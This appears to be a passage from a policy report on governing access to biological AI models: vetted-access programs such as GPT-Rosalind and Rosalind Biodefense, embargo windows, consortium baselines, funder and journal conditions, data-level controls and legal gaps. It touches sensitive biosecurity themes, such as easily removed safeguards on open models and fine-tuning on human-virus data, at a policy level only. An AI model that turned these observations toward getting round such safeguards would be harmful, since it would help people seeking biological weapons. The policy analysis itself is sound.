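OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind on April 16, 2026, to qualified business customers in the United States. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In June, OpenAI extended the offer to eligible organizations worldwide, as announced in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. The preview period ended on September 11.

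OpenAI vets organizations more than individuals. An applicant organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, limit access to people with an approved need, and have procedures for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person responsible for safety. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form led to a step in which the person applying passed a government ID check and supplied basic business information.

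OpenAI's current help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, describes how an organization gets access. An authorized member verifies the organization and describes its research and intended use. If OpenAI approves the application, an owner or administrator of the organization's account accepts the terms and authorizes activation. The organization then turns the model on for approved users. One university laboratory's approval doesn't extend to everyone with an email address at that university.

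OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind in two tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments, and it uses GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology, includes GPT-Rosalind-6 and requires a further review. In OpenAI's own tests on tasks from working researchers, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 61.3% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 44.0%. A laboratory that fails the further review therefore gets the weaker model even for harmless work.

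OpenAI has added other access routes for people who don't fit the main one. In October, it introduced sponsored access for academic labs, described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. A Russian news report, *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), puts the limit at 30 free seats for up to 12 months.

| Route | Who may apply | What OpenAI offers |
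|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Eligible organizations worldwide | The 5.5 model, for everyday research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organizations that pass a further review | The GPT-6 and 5.5 models, for frontier biology |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Free seats for up to a year, without API access |
| Rosalind Biodefense developer program | Qualified teams worldwide with defensive projects | Free API use |
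| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations | OpenAI's general models, for legitimate biological work |

Approved organizations may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work and may not build it into a product for outside customers. This stops unvetted people from reaching the model through someone else's software. It also stops approved organizations from selling a rival service, so the restriction serves both safety and commercial purposes, as AlphaFold 3's restrictions did. According to Infobae, a qualified person must also review the model's results before they inform experiments, publications or major decisions.

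OpenAI's application page, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, includes the contract for its general models. A customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion and change the terms by posting a new version online. A consortium could copy the 24-hour rule into its own license, but a laboratory whose three-year project depended on the model would worry about the other two clauses.

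### Rosalind Biodefense

In late May 2026 OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense for people who build defenses against outbreaks and attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two tracks. One gives developers of defensive tools sponsored access and technical support. The other lets selected agencies of the US government and its allies use GPT-Rosalind for approved public health and biodefense missions.

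The first users included Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CEPI, and Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software that screens DNA orders by what each sequence does.

Applicants to the developer track explain their project, how they will conduct it responsibly and how they will share the results. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* says the company receives too many applications to give detailed feedback on unsuccessful ones, though applicants may revise and resubmit them. IBBIS gives its reasons for rejecting an application and invites a reply. A popular consortium would also receive too many applications to do this unless it paid for more reviewers.

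OpenAI's June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, sets further limits. Government users work on missions with a defined scope, and experts review scientific results the model helped produce. Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research (broadly, experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful). OpenAI also promises to publish high-level findings and methods when doing so would not create new hazards, but the company itself decides what is safe to publish.

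### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* reports that Anthropic also withheld protein design and other research biology capabilities from general access in its most capable model. The company noted the restriction when it announced that Claude had successfully designed protein binders for 14 targets. It said that, without robust safety measures, such capabilities could help people develop bioweapons.

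Google DeepMind already limits access to AlphaProteo. In its newest promise, made to the British government, the company says it "will look to provide" trusted access to its frontier Gemini models and its specialized science models. The promise is tentative, but it covers both general and specialized models, which a consortium would also need to cover.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

That promise is part of the plan for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab's funding consists of £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in company commitments, according to a government statement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.

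The companies are therefore contributing services, mostly their own. Credits are valued at what the company would have charged, so the commitments may cost OpenAI and Anthropic considerably less than £200 million. The lab will also get access to biological models from Basecamp Research, a British company.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. Its partners will include Britain's public health, animal health and defense science agencies.

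One public-interest body has obtained promises of access from several competing companies at once, which is a useful precedent for a consortium. Few universities could have done that alone. But the lab will still be using other people's models. OpenAI provides its share of the access through its own program, and the government's statement includes no rule for what happens if a company narrows its terms. A lab that built a national warning system on one company's model would need to have a replacement ready.

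### The embargo window

Vetted access can also be temporary, giving defenders a head start before a model reaches everyone else. Trump and colleagues propose an embargo window for this purpose. They connect it to Collingridge's dilemma, the idea that people can steer a technology most easily while they know little about it and have less control by the time they understand it. Biological AI shortens the time between those two points.

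An example of vetted access comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and shared it with about 50 partners, who used it to look for flaws in software. Anthropic says the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company then extended access to about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries. Delaying general release gave the partners time to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool.

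Trump and colleagues suggest that the trigger for restrictions in biology might be a demonstrated ability to get around a safeguard or lower the barriers to sensitive work. A model's name or a company's press release should not be enough. A written account would state the trigger, the evidence needed for release, the evaluators invited and who has authority to decide. If the account names the ability precisely, the developer can restrict only that ability and lift the restriction more easily.

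Defenders could use the delay to audit the model, update DNA screening, check that diagnostic tests still worked, and run public health exercises. The delay would end once it had produced a result, which could also be a revised access policy or a public explanation of the remaining risk.

In May 2026 President Donald Trump postponed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before release. Buntz (2026) observed in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that OpenAI was left to set its own terms for early government access in biology. An order on cybersecurity followed on June 2. It directs agencies to develop a classified testing process, and developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its planned release.

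Trump and colleagues welcome the order as a sign that governments now see a role for themselves before models are released. But they think 30 days suits software much better than biology. Programmers can often analyze and repair a flaw quickly, whereas assessing a model's biological behavior may take weeks or months. They also object that a voluntary, partly classified American channel would leave out foreign institutions, although outbreaks cross borders.

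Even with a longer delay, the comparison with cybersecurity has limits, because nobody can update human immunity the way a software company can send a repair to millions of computers. Even CEPI's ambitious target for a new vaccine is 100 days. A consortium would therefore have to choose defensive work it could finish in a tolerable time. Updating DNA screening is the best candidate because it is largely a software problem. Trump and colleagues propose pilots on updating DNA screening, on disease surveillance, and on vaccines and treatments. Each pilot would publish its methods, a summary of an independent audit and a record of which defenses had improved.

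Because nobody can recall published weights, a consortium with few reviewers should reserve embargoes for models that members intend to publish in full.

### Who counts as a trusted user

Anthropic's first partners had large security teams and close relationships with the company. Trump and colleagues argue that a similar group would fail in biology because the expertise is spread across universities, hospitals, public health laboratories, DNA suppliers and surveillance networks in many countries. A few firms and government partners would miss dangers that a hospital laboratory or an epidemiologist abroad might recognize. Other scientists might also see the arrangement as a hierarchy that excluded them.

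A narrow definition of a trusted user would tend to favor people who already have cloud contracts, government connections and prestige. Trump and colleagues would judge applicants by their role, competence, accountability and safeguards. They list biosafety officers, agricultural health authorities and scientists in regions likely to suffer outbreaks among the people who can reduce risk in practice.

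OpenAI's rules only partly meet this standard. Ama Mensah, the imaginary vaccine researcher in Ghana, cannot use the Academic Plan, which is for US universities. Her university could apply as an institution and pay, or she could request free use through Rosalind Biodefense, which accepts applicants from any country and would suit a vaccine project. On the main route, her university would have to show it had insider-risk controls and a named safety lead. Moderna can easily meet those requirements, but a small institute might have to set up both from scratch.

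The requirements are reasonable, since an institution that cannot control its own accounts is poorly placed to safeguard a risky model. Poorer institutions should still have to meet them, and a consortium could help by offering shared training and a standard set of policies for universities to adopt.

### Company rules and a common baseline

The strongest argument for letting the companies control access is that they act quickly. OpenAI expanded access from US business customers to organizations worldwide in about two months and added a free academic plan within six months. The gene synthesis companies took eight years to update their shared protocol. OpenAI also pays for the servers, identity checks and monitoring that Rivera considered beyond most academic groups.

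OpenAI's program already includes pre-release evaluation, closed weights and access for verified users, as the proposed consortium would. But it does not offer approved institutions the weights, so their scientists cannot study GPT-Rosalind's internal workings. It also lacks the consortium's common baseline. If OpenAI approved Mensah, she would still have to apply separately to Anthropic, which might ask for different evidence. OpenAI's published terms also do not require it to warn other hosts about a customer it has expelled.

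Separate rules also make test results harder to compare. On October 30 OpenAI publicly corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a biology test run by the outside evaluator SecureBio, from 61.6% to 59.2%, because Astra could search the web and the models it was compared with could not. The error was small, but if two runs by the same evaluator can differ in this way, readers should be cautious about comparing results from companies that each choose their own tests. A baseline could set the test conditions, including whether a model may use the web.

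The risk of private gatekeeping comes from combining these powers in one company. OpenAI sells GPT-Rosalind to drug developers and also decides which scientists may use it. It could favor large customers, or refuse a researcher who wanted to publish criticism of the model. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because OpenAI's program pages don't list how many applicants it has accepted or refused. An embargo could serve the same commercial interests, and Trump and colleagues add that a developer might use one to limit its liability.

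A company could join a consortium without giving up its own access program. Members might agree on what counts as a verified institution, give reasons for refusals, and let an outside panel hear appeals, but each could still set stricter rules. The agreement could preserve companies' ability to act quickly by letting them tighten access first and explain why afterwards. Companies would lose some discretion, but they could better defend themselves against charges of favoritism and rely on checks that other members had already made.

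Such an agreement would improve access to models that are already closed. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that she is more concerned about open-source biological tools and data, including those from universities, because companies already restrict much of what they own.

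## Developers who do not join, and what could reach them

The large AI companies restrict their own models, but surveys of biological AI tools have found safeguards on at most about 3% of them. Any developer outside a consortium could still publish a dangerous model for everyone to download. Funders, journals, hosting sites, data controls and laws could each influence some of these developers, but as of December 2026, no law appears to require anyone to test a specialized biological design model before publishing it.

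### What the surveys counted

The 3% figure comes from a survey of 375 tools cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The survey probably used an early version of a database from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development. Villalobos and Atanasov (2025) report in *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* that the database covered more than 360 models. Epoch AI later enlarged the database, and Hanke and colleagues report that fewer than 1.5% of the more than 1,100 models it then covered had any safeguard against misuse.

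Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* explains how the larger survey worked. Researchers searched academic databases and preprint servers for papers that introduced biological models, then used language models to filter the papers and extract details about the models. People reviewed 72 of the 1,196 models in the final database in detail, and the rest have only AI-assisted annotations. The researchers also checked by hand every entry that listed a safeguard. That would catch safeguards the software had wrongly reported, but not those it had missed, so the true share of models with safeguards may be a little higher.

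The two percentages differ mainly because the second survey covered many more models. Three percent of 375 is about 11 models, and 1.5% of 1,196 is about 18. The larger survey added new categories of model as well as recent releases, so the lower percentage doesn't show that developers became less careful. Outsiders can't easily check which models counted as having safeguards, because Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* tells readers to request that part of the data.

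Most biological models pose little danger and don't need safeguards, so a low percentage isn't alarming in itself. The Global Risk Index, which rates that danger, is more informative. Of the 13 tools in its highest category of concern, eight (61.5%) were fully open source. With so few tools, reclassifying one would change that figure by almost eight percentage points. The index also counts availability toward a tool's score, so the link between openness and high concern is partly a result of the scoring method.

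*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues) notes that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed. Keeping the names private may stop attackers from using the index as a guide, but it also prevents a consortium from using the published results to decide which developers to approach first.

Even a few open tools of high concern matter, because anyone can copy them. Safeguards on the other models may also be weaker than the surveys imply. Hanke and colleagues report that developers generally choose safeguards case by case and that nobody outside each project tests whether its safeguards work.

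### Why some developers will stay outside

Developers of biological AI tools are spread across the world. Zakaria reports that the 1,131 tools in the initial search for the Global Risk Index came from 76 countries, and the 57 finalists came from 24. Most of the finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a consortium would have to keep recruiting new developers.

Large models come from fewer places than smaller ones. In *AI and biosecurity*, Doni Bloomfield and colleagues examined 59 publications that introduced biological models and found that 83% had an author in the United States, the United Kingdom, China or Germany. Of the 20 models trained with the most computing power, 18 had a US author. Recruiting in those four countries could therefore bring in the developers of most large models, but it would miss many smaller, specialized models, which can be just as worrying.

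A small model can be cheap to train. Moulange and colleagues estimated that the computing for one training run of RoseTTAFold would cost $10,000, based on Google Cloud's September 2023 price of about $1,267 a month for each graphics processor. The estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data collection, which can cost much more, but an established laboratory already has staff and can often use public data.

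The large number of developers also makes agreement harder. The White House's 2023 voluntary commitments on AI initially covered only seven companies. Moulange and colleagues expected best practices for biological models to take longer to develop, and suggested working on them at academic conferences and through collaborations such as Rosetta Commons.

Some developers will have reasons to refuse to join. Academics gain credit when others use their models, and universities and companies reward people who publish quickly. A scientist who shares Rivera's view that the threats remain poorly defined might also decline on principle.

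No consortium can do much about the models already online. Within weeks of the first Evo model's release, other scientists had fine-tuned its weights on viruses that infect humans, which the developers had deliberately left out of the training data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the scientists used a harmless family of viruses. Someone intending harm could have used the same method.

### How gaps in membership add up

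A voluntary rule becomes much less reliable as more groups gain the ability to build the same model. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 20 groups can build a certain dangerous model, and each has a 90% chance of following the baseline and keeping the weights closed. If the groups decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes the weights is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

If five capable groups are each 90% likely to follow the baseline, independently of one another, the chance that all five keep the model closed is 0.9^5, or about 59%. With 20 groups, each would need to be about 99.5% likely to follow the baseline for the model to have a 90% chance of staying closed.

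The calculation assumes that each group decides independently. In practice, groups share funders, training and professional norms, so they may tend to follow or ignore the baseline together. In the extreme case where all 20 always make the same choice, the chance that nobody publishes rises to 90%. A funder that sets one rule for many laboratories could therefore achieve more than the calculation suggests, but if it dropped the rule, many of them might abandon the baseline at once.

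The calculation also assumes that every group is equally careful, but a consortium will probably attract the more careful ones. The table divides the same 20 groups into 15 members and five outsiders, again using invented probabilities and assuming that each group decides independently.

| Chance that each member keeps the model closed | Chance that each outsider does | Chance that nobody publishes it |
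|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 14% |
| 100% | 70% | 17% |
| 99% | 90% | 51% |

Getting members to comply perfectly barely raises the chance of success, while getting outsiders to be more careful more than triples it. Once its members mostly comply, a consortium would therefore gain more by influencing outsiders than by policing members more strictly. With DNA suppliers, by contrast, each additional company that screens orders removes one source of unscreened DNA, even if others continue to free ride.

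A consortium that cannot prevent an open release may still delay it. Suppose five groups ignore the baseline, and each finishes a comparable model at a random time over the next three years. The first open release would then come after six months on average. If the consortium recruited three of the five, the average would rise to a year.

As with an embargo, the delay is useful only if someone uses it to improve a defense. Six months could be enough for DNA suppliers to update their screening software. The delay would be shorter if members published enough detail for outsiders to rebuild the model, as they did with AlphaFold 3.

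### Which attackers access limits can stop

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the researchers assessed what different kinds of attacker could do at each step, from the first idea to a finished weapon. They then looked for places where a defense would slow the attacker down.

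An attacker with few resources might fail if they could not get the necessary information or materials. Well-resourced or technically sophisticated groups might get around access controls entirely. A state, for example, could train its own model or steal one. Against these groups, the strategy relies on deterrence, which means convincing them that an attack would achieve too little to justify the consequences they would face. Public health preparedness contributes to deterrence because an attack does less damage if doctors can detect and contain an outbreak quickly.

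Biological design models still take skill to use, so the people most able to misuse them today are often the ones access limits are least likely to stop. This weakens the case for closed release. Closed release is more useful against less skilled people, who may become a greater danger as AI agents become able to run the models for them. Axios reports that the RAND team has been studying this possibility. If agents make the models easy to use, keeping a new model's weights closed will matter more than it does now, unless equally capable models are already available for download.

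General-purpose models with open weights could supply some of the missing skill. In an interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra described tests in which several such models were about as capable as the leading closed ones, and their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. A lone attacker could therefore combine an altered general-purpose model with an open biological design model, and neither developer would see the requests. Guerra also noted that getting information from a model is only one small step toward an attack, since the attacker would still need to obtain materials and make the agent work.

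RAND's researchers also propose a central system for sharing and combining warning signs, which no organization could provide alone. Someone planning an attack might try several models, approach different DNA suppliers and buy equipment from separate companies. Each company would see only a little of this activity, and it might look harmless. Consortium members could report suspicious requests to their APIs. If someone used an open model on a private computer, however, members would have nothing to report, and the first visible sign might be a DNA order.

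### Conditions on research money

A funder can influence a laboratory that has never heard of the consortium. The funder sees the proposal before the laboratory trains the model, and can withhold money if it refuses to take precautions. The funder could also require grantees to follow the consortium's baseline without making them join.

NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* is the closest existing agreement. Funders that sign it promise to review the biosecurity of proposals before funding them, check on researchers afterwards, and put a named person or team in charge of this work. They also agree to write an implementation plan and share good practices.

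The compact lists examples of how funders might do this. A grant agreement could require researchers to report changes to their plans that create new risks, such as a decision midway to train a model on dangerous viruses. The agreement could also let the funder review data and papers for security risks, and suspend or end the grant after a serious violation. The funder could inspect laboratories and examine research plans from time to time. These are suggestions, so two signatories could adopt very different rules.

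The compact's suggested reviews cover computational research that could cause harm if someone turned a digital design into biological material. But Hanke and colleagues reported in June 2026 that NTI's guidance for carrying out these reviews didn't yet apply to computational work. They recommended expanding the compact to cover such work and recruiting more funders. Until the guidance covers biological design models, a grant officer has little help deciding whether a proposed model needs closed weights.

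Government funders have gone little further. The 2024 US policy on dual-use research, whose planned replacement had not been issued by June 2026, recommended that institutions voluntarily review computational models that directly enable someone to design a dangerous new pathogen or toxin. In 2025, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, issued a statement that names AI among the technologies that could create risks in pathogen research. The statement encourages scientists to seek independent advice and says that UKRI's grant terms address misuse, but UKRI has published no further details of how this works.

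Funding conditions can be strong when a government enforces them. Under the US policy of November 2026 on DNA purchases, a researcher can lose federal money for up to five years. Universities would take a similar penalty seriously if it applied to publishing a high-risk model without the agreed tests, but the DNA policy doesn't penalize that.

Grant conditions have the least influence on developers who don't need grants. Companies can raise money from investors or customers, and Bloomfield and colleagues expected industry to produce a growing share of leading biological models as the computing needed to train them increased. An academic group could also pay for a $10,000 training run out of its general budget without describing the model in a proposal. A funder could cover some of these models by applying its conditions to all the biological models a laboratory releases during the grant.

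### Journals and hosting sites

Scientists need publications, so a journal can influence developers in any country, whoever funds them. It could ask authors whether they tested for capabilities of concern before release and refuse to publish the paper if they did not.

Journals usually check a model too late to stop its release. Arc released Evo 2's weights in February 2025, but *Nature* did not publish the paper until 2026. Many biological models are also released without any peer review, according to Hanke and colleagues.

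Journals could help more by making it easier to keep a model closed. If an editor insists on public weights, a developer who follows the consortium's baseline may lose a publication to a competitor who doesn't. A journal could accept restricted weights when a developer documents a specific safety reason, as long as reviewers can test the model in confidence.

A hosting site can set conditions when a model is released. Many developers distribute models through a few well-known sites because users can easily find and install them there. Hugging Face lets developers decide whether users must register before downloading a model. A site could instead require registration for certain biological models, or ask uploaders whether a model was trained on sensitive pathogen data. It could ask the same about altered versions of existing models, which may be more dangerous than the originals.

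The staff of a general hosting site would struggle to judge the answers. They could not get a list of risky models from the published Global Risk Index, but its planned successor might help. RAND intends to search the web automatically for new biological tools and have software sort them before experts review the important ones. However, RAND will share the more detailed assessments only with trusted government users and give the public high-level summaries, so hosting sites would need some access to the assessments to act on them.

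A developer who dislikes a hosting site's rules can put the weights on a university server or another site, and people can copy them from there. Removing a dangerous model from a popular site would still make it harder for casual users to find. That could slow an unskilled person, though probably not a determined group. No major journal or hosting site appears to have made tests for dangerous biological capabilities a condition of publishing a model. Hanke and colleagues found no standardized framework for reducing these risks in either academia or the private sector as of June 2026.

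### Controlling data instead of models

A developer who never joins the consortium still needs data to train a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, published in February 2026, proposes controlling the small share of new biological data that would contribute most to dangerous capabilities. These controls could constrain developers outside the consortium because producing such data takes expensive laboratory work, whereas many people can write training code. If the hazardous data were hard to obtain, developers could also publish more models openly, since attackers would have less material for fine-tuning them.

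The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels. They have no connection to the similarly named biosafety levels for laboratories.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on the amount a user can obtain |
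| 2 | How viruses that might cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or avoid detection | Verified identity, with a physical security key |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, on protected computers |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest security |

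The controls at the upper levels could work much like a release rule. The operator of the protected computers could stop researchers from removing the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data. Before letting other models leave, the operator could require safety tests and an agreement about safeguards. Developers outside the consortium would have to accept these terms to use the data.

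The proposal covers only newly created data. Scientists have already published large collections of viral sequences, which nobody can withdraw. The levels are also based on the assumption that models need measurements of what a virus does, such as how well it spreads, to acquire the most worrying abilities, though according to the proposal, some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can learn enough from public sequences, restricting new measurements will provide less protection, and the levels will need revision.

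Protected computers powerful enough to train AI models would be expensive, and small laboratories would need help to use them. Some of the proposed security methods are immature, and one of them, hiding sensitive data from researchers throughout their work, may prove impossible. The proposal would lift the restrictions on a pathogen during a major outbreak, when sharing data quickly can save more lives than withholding it.

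The United States would need a new independent body, a Pathogen Data Board, to run the system. Congress would create the Board, and its experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would write clear classification rules for all scientists, including those without government funding. A laboratory's lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. If Congress moved slowly, the National Institutes of Health could start with its own rules.

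The distrust of self-regulation behind this design is also relevant to a decentralized consortium. According to the proposal, scientists and their institutions probably should not control the whole process, because they may not be objective about their own research. The proposal also criticizes rules that ask scientists what outcome they can "reasonably anticipate", because different people will answer differently. Hanke and Pannu helped write the proposal, but their framework for reviewing models uses much the same question. Worked examples and outside reviewers would reduce the problem for a consortium, but its members would still have an interest in the result.

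As of December 2026, the levels are still a proposal, and the Board does not appear to exist. A consortium could apply the levels to its own members' data without waiting for Congress. That would keep some hazardous new data from outsiders, as long as laboratories outside the consortium didn't publish similar measurements.

### What existing laws miss

Laws can bind people who refuse every voluntary agreement, but existing laws, such as export controls, fit biological design models poorly. The United States requires licenses to send many dangerous goods and some technical information abroad. Moulange and colleagues explained in 2023 that the Commerce Department's rules generally exempted software that anyone could obtain on the internet, while the State Department's had no such exemption. It was unclear how these rules applied to biological models. Under the Commerce rules, a developer could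 escape the controls by making a model available to everyone, which is the riskiest way to release a dangerous one.

Legal liability would make developers pay for harm they helped cause. However, almost all open-source licenses disclaim responsibility for misuse, and Moulange and colleagues point out that any new liability law would have to deal with this custom. A lawsuit would also come only after the harm, and it would be hard to prove that a particular model contributed to an attack if the attacker had used it on a private computer.

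Newer AI rules mostly concern general-purpose models. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats biological risk as one of the systemic risks of such models (Peppin, 2025). GovAI warns that reporting rules based on training compute may also miss risky biological tools. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law.

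In June 2026, Hanke and colleagues found no legally binding requirement to reduce misuse risks from biological AI models. The US policy on DNA purchases that followed in November doesn't cover what developers should do before they release a model.

### The case for mandatory evaluation

Bloomfield and colleagues urged governments in 2024 to require evaluation before release for a narrow group of advanced biological models. They welcomed the protein designers' commitments as a first step but noted that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises alone for research on human subjects or work with live Ebola virus. Developers of biological models are also under pressure to publish, often lack expertise in biosecurity and have no standard way to assess risk.

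Under one proposal, a US federal agency could order an independent evaluation of a model before its release. If the tests found a serious danger, the agency could require safety measures, such as access only through an API. It would set its thresholds in advance and start from a presumption that models should be open. The rules would cover companies and universities, regardless of who funded the work.

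Two kinds of model would need evaluation. The first would be models trained with very large amounts of biological data and computing power, for example 10^26 operations. The second would be models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that was not widely available, such as new measurements linking a virus's genes to its ability to cause a pandemic.

These criteria would leave a large gap today. AlphaFold 3 used about 700 times less computing power than the example threshold, so the first criterion would not have covered it at that threshold. The second would probably not cover someone who fine-tuned Evo 2 on public sequences from human viruses, because that data was already widely available. Bloomfield and colleagues did not expect the models of 2024 to pose substantial risks, and they wanted regulators to be able to adjust the definition. A law written now would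 work better if it started from a model's likely capabilities.

Requiring an evaluation before release would not catch every later modification either. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the rules to account for the fact that fine-tuning an open model is often much cheaper than training a new one. An agency could have evaluators fine-tune a model before approving its release, but supervising everyone who altered it afterwards would be much harder.

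A US law could still cover many of the largest models, because American scientists often help build them. It would not bind a group working entirely abroad, and Americans could download any weights that group published. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore wanted countries to adopt similar standards, but thought countries with the most advanced AI should put effective evaluations first, even if that made standards less uniform.

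Hanke and colleagues warn that slow or inconsistent reviews could drive developers to places with weaker oversight. They want reviews to be quick and limited to a small share of models, with a voluntary trial before any requirement. A consortium could provide that trial by recording how long its reviews took, how often reviewers disagreed and which precautions developers followed. Legislators could use those records to decide which parts of the baseline to require of everyone.
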